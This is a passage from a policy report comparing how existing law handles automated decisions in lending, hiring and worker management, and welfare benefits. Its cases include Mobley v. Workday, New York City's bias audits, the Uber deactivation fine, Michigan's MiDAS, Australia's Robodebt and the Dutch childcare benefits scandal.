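The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), doubts that the case for the last of these is strong enough, since it would need public funding. All seven are proposals. According to the FCA, its chair welcomed them and credited the existing approach with helping the regulator keep pace, but that did not commit the board to adopting them.

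Mills also qualifies the headline finding of "sound" by suggesting that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over important technology suppliers and over some activities it doesn't now regulate.

The five stages also fit credit less neatly than they fit new products. A website that refuses a loan without human involvement already acts within set limits while staff monitor the results. The review describes its last stage this way, and expects the Consumer Duty to struggle there. An old-fashioned scoring formula may be easier to audit than an agent that keeps adapting, but some of the difficulties Mills expects in the coming years may already affect loan applicants. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after the UK left the EU, so these applicants depend more on the FCA's rules and on Britain's loosened version of Article 22.

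### The same sector, different verdicts

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that helps supervise banks, carried out a narrower exercise, comparing the AI Act with existing banking rules. Its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks were using AI in some form by September 2025. The Act classes the scoring of individual borrowers as high-risk, though not the detection of financial fraud, so banks needed to know whether it would conflict with the rules they already follow. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, the EBA concentrated on credit scoring and described how banking law already addresses key requirements of the Act. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

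South African regulators sound much less satisfied. *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* (Mawson, 2 December 2026) reports on a discussion paper from the country's conduct regulator, its central bank and the Prudential Authority, which supervises the financial health of banks and insurers. The conduct regulator said that the benefits of AI are real and documented, and that so is "the governance gap". In a 2024 survey, fewer than three in ten institutions using AI had board oversight and a process for validating models. Nine in ten called data privacy an ethical priority, but only 48% had ethical guidelines.

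The paper asks whether regulators should sort AI systems into high, medium and low risk, who inside a firm should be accountable for them, and how firms should manage outside suppliers. It proposes no rules. Comments are due in late February 2027.

These verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because the regulators examined different things. The EBA compared legal texts. Mills asked whether broad duties could cover new technology. The South African regulators looked at what firms had set up, and a firm can lack a validation process even under excellent rules. Europe may have the same gap between rules and practice. Linklaters also reports that the European Central Bank found only a few banks effectively applying data standards and adapting them to AI. An authority that inspects firms will therefore tend to find them behind, even where one that reads the statutes would probably find the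 law adequate.

The choice of witnesses probably matters too. Regulated firms know the British framework well and have spent money on complying with it, so their wish to keep it is only modest evidence that it protects customers. Mills is also an insider, who mentions with pride having helped to build the Consumer Duty. The conclusion could still be right. Consumer groups also contributed, and a broad duty has the advantage that the FCA can apply it to a product nobody foresaw.

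A bigger weakness is that the verdicts rest on statutes, submissions and surveys of firms, which can't show how many reliable people lenders turn away. Lenders don't know either, but a regulator could find out by having lenders give modest loans to a small random sample of applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off. The earlier lender earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. Suppose it lends to 1,000 people whose predicted risk is 25%. If the prediction is right, 250 default, the lender loses 250 overall and some borrowers are left with debts they can't pay, which is why the sample should be small. If only 150 default, the lender makes a profit of 250 and learns that it has been refusing good customers.

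## What does it show for hiring and managing workers?

A job, unlike a loan, puts a person under an employer's direction for much of the week. Software now helps employers choose among applicants, and after hiring it can assign shifts, measure output or lock a worker out of her job.

### What employment law is for

Much of labour law makes up for workers' weaker bargaining position, for example through minimum wages and protection against unfair dismissal. Labour law also aims at equal treatment, which EU law pursues further at work than in shops. Health and safety law makes employers responsible for risks from how they organise work, such as injuries caused by the pace.

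These purposes compete with the employer's freedom to choose and direct staff. An employer may turn down a suitable applicant because another seems better, and may tell employees what to do and check that they do it. The law restricts the employer's reasons and methods but mostly leaves the choice to the employer. A ban on ranking applicants or measuring work would remove a freedom that employment law deliberately allows.

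### Why rejected applicants rarely find out

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 60 of them could do it well, and the employer interviews ten. At least 50 suitable people get no interview even if the software makes no mistakes. A rejection therefore tells an applicant almost nothing about whether the software misjudged her. (Because the software looks for suitable people, a suitable applicant it rejects is a false negative, unlike the wrongly refused borrower.)

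The employer has little reason to look for such errors either. If the ten interviewees are good, it fills the job and never learns whether the applicants it rejected were good too. One missed interview is a fairly small loss, but the loss becomes large if many employers use the same software, as many lenders use the same credit score, or if the errors keep falling on the same group. Differences between groups only show up when many applications are compared, and no applicant can see other people's applications.

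### Experiments with matched CVs

Researchers can measure these differences by giving a model CVs that differ only in the name at the top, or by assigning names at random. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 invented CVs and had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than white men. The gaps would change an applicant's chance of passing the screen by roughly one to three percentage points.

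Even a two-point gap can affect how many interviews someone gets. If the software passes 11% of one group and 9% of another, someone from the second group who applies for 100 jobs can expect nine interviews instead of eleven.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such results depend heavily on the set-up. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be very selective, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Altering the models' internal representations of race and gender usually cut the gap to below 1%, but this requires access to the model's inner workings, which employers normally don't have.

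Some of the biases have nothing to do with protected characteristics. Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs and found that they picked whichever came first more than 60% of the time. In simulations by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), applicants who had written their CV with the same model that judged it were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own. Non-discrimination law generally doesn't cover this kind of unfair differentiation.

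Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the figures are weak evidence about the software employers were buying in late 2026. The direction of the bias changed with the model and the instructions, and that finding is more likely to hold for newer models. Testing a model before an employer configures it can therefore miss biases that appear afterward.

Human recruiters discriminate too. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers, and applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back, a gap about the size of those An and colleagues found. Having a person review the software's recommendations may not help much either. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI favoured one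 racial group, participants followed its advice up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, though, and the American judges and admissions officers in earlier studies were much harder to sway.

### *Mobley v. Workday*: can an applicant sue the vendor?

The main test of existing American law is a case against Workday, which says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, according to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026).

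American employment discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that it was an employment agency. But she let him argue that it was an agent. He alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding whom to reject and whom to move forward. A spreadsheet maker does not take on that role, even if an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants.

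Lin decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. No court has yet found that Workday acted as an agent or discriminated against anyone. The agent theory matters because Mobley would otherwise have to sue the employers one by one, and each may know little about how the software works.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject further classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

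- Each employer switches the features on and configures them, and its recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge agency job by job.
- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the software scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over doesn't include it.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

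The last argument is weaker than it looks, because most job applications end in rejection or silence, and a comparison this crude would miss a gap of a few percentage points. The points about missing evidence are stronger, but they also count against the law. People can't show that software scored them if nobody told them, and an age gap can't be measured without knowing applicants' ages.

The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the applicants will have to bring individual suits, which few could afford. The statutory ban on discrimination by race or sex is fairly secure, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and a federal agency can't remove it by rewriting a regulation, as the CFPB did for credit. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases in 2025, so private suits like Mobley's now matter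 more.

Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Jordan Mills, 2026). But an applicant still has to prove the discrimination.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to produce the missing evidence with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that screens applicants with an automated tool must have the tool tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it.

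The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 / 30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city defines this narrowly: the tool's output must outweigh every other criterion or override a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool qualifies,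 so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is ignoring the law or exempt from it.

The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency's staff had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

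The agency relied on complaints from people who had no way of knowing they had grounds to complain. Mills puts the fines at up to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, but they deter nobody if the agency doesn't look for violations. The audits also leave out age and disability, so even full compliance would not have helped with most of Mobley's claim.

This record is stronger evidence against the law's design than against testing itself. A better law would cover any tool that ranks or rejects applicants, and would require employers to file the test results with a regulator. It would also require them to tell applicants if software has scored them, which is information the opt-in plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack.

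### When software manages the work

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "algorithmic management" for software that wholly or partly automates tasks managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, which covered ordinary firms as well as delivery apps. The OECD found at least one such tool in 79% of the firms in four European countries and 90% of the American firms. Many of these tools do little more than record working hours.

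Workers usually notice these errors at once. A driver whose app stops offering rides knows that something has gone wrong, though she may not know why. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The paper also reports interviews in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides for fear of lower ratings. The survey figures are self-reported, but they suggest that mistaken deactivations are common.

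The threshold formula shows why a platform might tolerate wrongful suspensions. In an invented example, suspending an honest driver costs the platform 20 euros, because another driver takes most of her rides, while missing a dishonest one costs it 180 euros. The platform should then suspend anyone whose probability of fraud exceeds 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%. If the calculation also includes the 1,000 euros in earnings that the honest driver loses, the threshold rises to 1,020 / (1,020 + 180), or 85%.

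Existing law can apply to such decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros for deactivating drivers automatically, in breach of the GDPR. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that no human took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings. Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and will appeal. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

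The fine is a strong warning to other platforms, but it was slow to arrive. It concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022 and followed a complaint that a French human rights group made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, and a Swiss group is preparing a separate action to seek compensation.

### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted a directive specific to platform work. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. The directive presumes that they are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its main rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

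Some of those rules ban particular uses of data. A platform's automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or her private conversations. They may not collect data while she is neither working nor offering to work, predict whether she will join a union, or infer characteristics such as her ethnic origin, health or migration status. These bans apply however accurate the predictions are, and a platform that correctly identified likely strikers could do more damage than one that guessed badly.

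**Human oversight** means the platform must review the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The people who do this need the training and authority to overrule the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so.

The strictest rule covers suspension and dismissal, and requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for consent or contracts. The platform must also give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and answer any request for a review within two weeks. An employee could still approve hundreds of suspensions a day with little thought, but the written reasons make this riskier for the platform because they give workers something specific to challenge.

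Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had put parts of it into effect, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, had urged the government to present one, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees without Employers*.

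A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has transposed it into national law, so a courier in Berlin whose app suspends her automatically still has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

### Should every worker have these protections?

A warehouse employee may face the same pressures as a courier when software sets her pace and scores her output, but the directive doesn't protect her because she doesn't work through a platform. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law for workplaces in general (*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). Agence Europe quotes the Commission's commitment to respond with a legislative act, pending talks with unions and employers.

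The Commission plans to include the subject in a Quality Jobs Act. In August it was still open whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area it had identified, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026). On 30 November, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that the responsible commissioner hoped for a proposal in early December (*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, 2026).

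Employers' groups reply that existing labour and data law is enough. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise wants the Act to focus on simplification, competitiveness and respect for national labour models, as Lilliehöök writes in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*. In Sweden, unions and employers settle many working conditions by agreement, and a detailed EU statute could interfere with these agreements.

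The employers have a good case on dismissal. Ordinary employees in most EU countries can already challenge an unfair dismissal in court, whether a manager or a computer made the decision. Couriers whom a platform treats as self-employed usually can't. Requiring a human to decide would therefore add less protection for a warehouse employee than for one of these couriers, though it would also cost the warehouse employer little.

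Their case is weaker on monitoring and pace. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets. Safety law requires employers to assess risks to health, which should include an exhausting pace, but an inspector who doesn't know how the software sets targets will struggle to judge them. The AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, but not software that infers them from written messages.

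The rules most worth extending are therefore the data bans and a specific duty to assess how automated targets affect workers' health. Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining over how employers introduce and design these systems. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that this would work everywhere, but the result counts against the claim that consultation must make firms less competitive.

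None of this would do much for rejected applicants. Unions and works councils mainly represent current employees, who may have little interest in how the software screens applicants. Rejected applicants need a regulator that can demand the screening results, whatever happens to the Quality Jobs Act.

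## What does it show for welfare benefits?

A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but unemployment benefit is only available from the state. If the benefit office wrongly stops a claimant's payments, she has to persuade the same office to restart them, usually while she is running out of money.

### Why a wrong accusation costs more than the disputed sum

Benefits exist to support people who have little else to live on. Under the principle of legality, an office must pay what the statute grants and may demand money back only if the statute allows it. Good administration entitles claimants to reasons and a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before they cut off welfare payments. Equal treatment forbids officials from suspecting people because of their origin. Lawmakers also want officials to be careful with public money, because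 taxpayers fund every overpayment.

Suppose an office wrongly withholds 400 euros a month from a claimant who lives on 1,200 euros and has no savings. She misses her rent, borrows at high interest and may lose her home, which a later repayment won't restore. Sheehy and Ng report in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that false debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme cost some people their housing and food, and that some killed themselves. By contrast, when an office misses a small overpayment, the state loses roughly that sum.

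### Michigan: an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find and punish benefit fraud. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they thought too punitive. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how a case could proceed:

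1. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned it all before losing her job then seemed to have worked while on benefits.
2. The software sent her a questionnaire, often by posting it to her online account and sending an email that didn't mention fraud. It checked claims from the previous six years, so many of these people no longer received benefits and had little reason to look.
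3. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she ticked "I needed the money", even if she also denied giving false information.
4. MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take her tax refund and part of her wages.

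Michigan law defines fraud as intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to establish intent. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 and appealed on time. The agency took his tax refund anyway, then admitted that he had been entitled to his benefits, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases before the agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The agency re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The much-quoted 93% covers only cases handled entirely by computer (Associated Press, 2017). The final review covered 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The agency reversed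 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in total.

Most of these people had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to deceive anyone. The error rates therefore measure false accusations of fraud, and a smaller share owed nothing. But a fraud finding on an overpayment of 1,000 dollars could cost the claimant 5,000. If wrongly taking 5,000 dollars is five times as bad as failing to recover 1,000, the threshold formula requires a probability of fraud above 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. The final review upheld only 15% of the computer's findings.

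The agency had little financial reason to notice wrongful penalties, because they counted as income in its accounts, while missed fraud counted as a loss. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the state legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

Staff could decide cases using the same if-then rules as the software, which makes the investigators' high error rate less surprising. It was also hard to establish which decisions were automated. In one lawsuit the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated" in the plaintiffs' sense, although its own review attributed almost two thirds of the cases it covered to the computer. Such a dispute could hold up a claim under a right that depends on whether a decision was "solely" automated.

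MiDAS broke existing law, but that law left a gap in compensation. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that the agency had violated the federal Social Security Act, for example by finding intent without staff assessing it and relying on estimated wages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement, which received final court approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). But time limits had cut the group from an estimated 40,000 people to 8,205, of whom 3,206 filed claims, as MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports.

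### Australia: false debts from correct incomes

Robodebt had the same flaw as Michigan's wage-spreading, but over a whole year. From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. The checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. Where the department lacked details, it divided the annual income evenly across the year.

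Suppose a shop worker earns 26,000 Australian dollars from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, so she appears to have earned 1,000 dollars in each. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, her entitlement appears to fall by 450 dollars, to 50. The benefits office then tells her to repay 13 × 450 = 5,850 dollars, although both she and the tax office gave the right figures.

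She could disprove the debt with old payslips if she still had them. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress. The government also used private debt collectors.

*Accountability and justice* reports that the government raised 1.73 billion dollars in false debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly 4,000 dollars each, and sought almost 752 million dollars from 381,000 of them. Other counts of the people affected are higher. Sheehy and Ng give more than 450,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

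Robodebt also broke existing law, because an annual average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using the method. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. The New Daily (2023) reports that a Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. In its final report, the commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". In a sealed chapter, it recommended that the authorities consider action against several people (JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

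In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts and agreed to a 1.2-billion-dollar settlement, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. A court approved a second settlement in June 2026, and the total cost to the government now exceeds 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is more than the face value of the false debts. About 125,000 people are due compensation under the second settlement. The government planned to exempt these payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and Parliament passed the necessary law in September 2026 (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)).

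### The Netherlands: the law itself was harsh

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get a benefit that covers part of the cost. For years the tax authority demanded the whole benefit back if parents couldn't prove they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare costs 10,000 euros, and the state pays 8,000 and the parent 2,000. A parent who can prove only 1,500 euros of her share would have to repay all 8,000. Under a proportionate rule, 9,500 euros of the costs would count and she would repay 400.

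From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Parents recognised as victims became entitled to at least 30,000 euros.

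The discrimination broke existing law, but the demands for full repayment were harder to challenge. The country's highest administrative court had long accepted the tax authority's reading of the benefits statute, and rejected it only in October 2019. Until then, a family that went to court would usually lose. Article 22 of the GDPR would often not have applied either, because officials took part in the decisions. The most important reform was to change the benefits law to let officials consider proportionality and hardship.

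SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate Dutch system that combined data from several public bodies, such as records of work, benefits, taxes and housing, to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods to mark people for possible investigation, usually without telling them. It did not stop anyone's payments.

Parliament gave SyRI a detailed legal basis in 2014, but in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal. Human rights law thus provided protection that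 the statute lacked.

### What the three questions would have shown before launch

The table applies the test to what officials or lawmakers could have known beforehand.

| System | Purpose at risk | A check on errors and their costs | What the law already did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Punish only deliberate deception, after hearing the person | Have staff investigate a sample of the computer's fraud findings before sending any demands | Forbade the practice, but offered little compensation |
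| Robodebt | Base each payment on what the person earned at the time | Compare averages with payslips for a few hundred people | Forbade the practice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Treat people equally and keep demands in proportion to mistakes | Work out what a family would owe after a small mistake, and compare checks by nationality | Forbade the discrimination, but courts allowed full repayment demands |
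| SyRI | Protect private life and let people contest suspicion | Record how often a flag led to proven fraud, in richer and poorer areas | Authorised the system, in breach of human rights law |

Asking the first question would have been enough to expose the problems with Robodebt and MiDAS. Anyone could see without statistics that a yearly average can't show what someone earned in March, or that an unopened email doesn't prove intent. A small trial would then have shown how common the errors were and given lawmakers figures for the base-rate calculation.

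The test would have been less useful against faults that appeared after launch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a major problem with importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. Lawmakers can't find a fault like that in a plan, so someone has to keep checking decisions once the system is running.

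The test also relies on people who want to know the answers. Australian officials had been warned about the law, and Michigan's contractor saw reluctance to punish as an obstacle. Dutch politicians had pressed for tougher action against fraud, and might have answered the second question by pointing to the money at stake. Publishing written answers would at least have made the claimants' side harder to ignore.

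### Simple rules can do the damage

MiDAS followed if-then rules, and Robodebt's central mistake involved only simple arithmetic. Of the systems described here, the Dutch childcare model is the clearest example of machine learning. Sheehy and Ng call Robodebt AI, but their broad definition includes systems that apply rules written in advance.

The EU's AI Act uses a narrower definition. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Systems that assess eligibility for benefits are on the Act's high-risk list, but a European office that copied Robodebt's arithmetic would probably not be subject to the duties for high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

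A new Australian privacy rule avoids this problem. From 10 December 2026, organisations must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the rule may cover ordinary software, even if a person makes the final decision. For welfare, it makes sense to define a law's scope by the decision's effect on the claimant, since a false debt does the same harm whatever software produced it.

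### Do public lawyers need new principles?

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that most principles of administrative law can already accommodate automation. Courts have never demanded a complete account of how an agency reached its decision. If an agency fines a food company for storing food too warm, it has to show that its thermometer is accurate, but it doesn't have to explain how a thermometer works. Similarly, an agency that uses an algorithm could describe what the algorithm is for and show that it has been properly tested. Automation might also make decisions less arbitrary. Among the 15 busiest judges in one US disability benefits office, the share of claims granted ranged from less than 10% to more than 90%.

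Coglianese fears that automating welfare decisions would remove empathy. Officials may listen to a claimant and acknowledge her situation in a way software can't. But a right to a human decision would also preserve human mistakes, so he prefers a right to human empathy, which could mean having someone to talk to and getting help with the process.

Sheehy and Ng think government needs new institutions as well as old principles. Under their "Golden Rule", a system could grant a benefit by itself, but an official would have to review every refusal. This resembles the German rule that lets insurers automate decisions that grant a customer's request in full. Sheehy and Ng would also give people an advocate against negative decisions and create a body to continually monitor whether systems are fair and accurate.

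The Golden Rule puts human effort where errors hurt claimants most. It would have to cover debt notices as well as refused applications, because Robodebt mainly reclaimed money the state had already paid. Human review also isn't enough by itself. In Michigan, investigators had handled thousands of the fraud findings that the agency later reversed. As with refused loans, a review helps little unless the official looks at evidence that the software didn't use.

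Diana-Urania Galetta and Herwig Hofmann, who study European administrative law, take a position between these two. They argue that existing principles can govern automated systems if lawmakers make those principles specific. For example, a general duty to give reasons could become a duty to tell claimants which data the office used, where it came from and how it led to the decision.

The aftermath of MiDAS supports them. Its notices explained why the agency thought a claimant had received too much, but not why it thought she had lied. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims, because the plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly showed that such procedures were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices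 were constitutional. A specific rule about what the notices must contain would have given officials clearer instructions and claimants a stronger case.

Coglianese is right that the main faults of MiDAS and Robodebt violated existing principles. His thermometer standard would also have ruled out averaging, since an agency that tested averaging against payslips would have found it unreliable. But nobody made the agencies pass such a test before using their systems, and claimants waited years for the courts. This supports Sheehy and Ng's proposal for a monitoring body, even if that body enforces only familiar law.

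### Australia's unfinished reform

In July 2023 the Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025). In July 2026 it made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework, as part of a wider set of AI safety priorities. It has not yet passed a general law on these decisions.

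Meanwhile, agencies have kept automating decisions. Since November 2025 a mandatory tool has set older people's level of home care funding from information that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override it, even when it placed someone at a lower level after their health had deteriorated. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports 834 requests for internal review and an ombudsman investigation. After Senate pressure, the government agreed to a fix, but it applies only to "clearly incorrect" results, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

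A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, went further by allowing computers to make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that such decisions would be harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August 2026. Automated penalties for unemployed people were due to resume in late October, more than two years after the government began suspending them because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. The employment department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

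Outsiders struggle to find out where agencies use these systems. In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a study of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they were automating decisions, and none published a policy on how they used the technology.

In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would apply to the whole federal government. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* says it would require agencies to disclose automated decisions, let humans override high-risk ones, and give people a right to review. It would also prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An article published by Kate Chaney MP (2026) says the government is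 developing its own safeguards and so is unlikely to support the bill.

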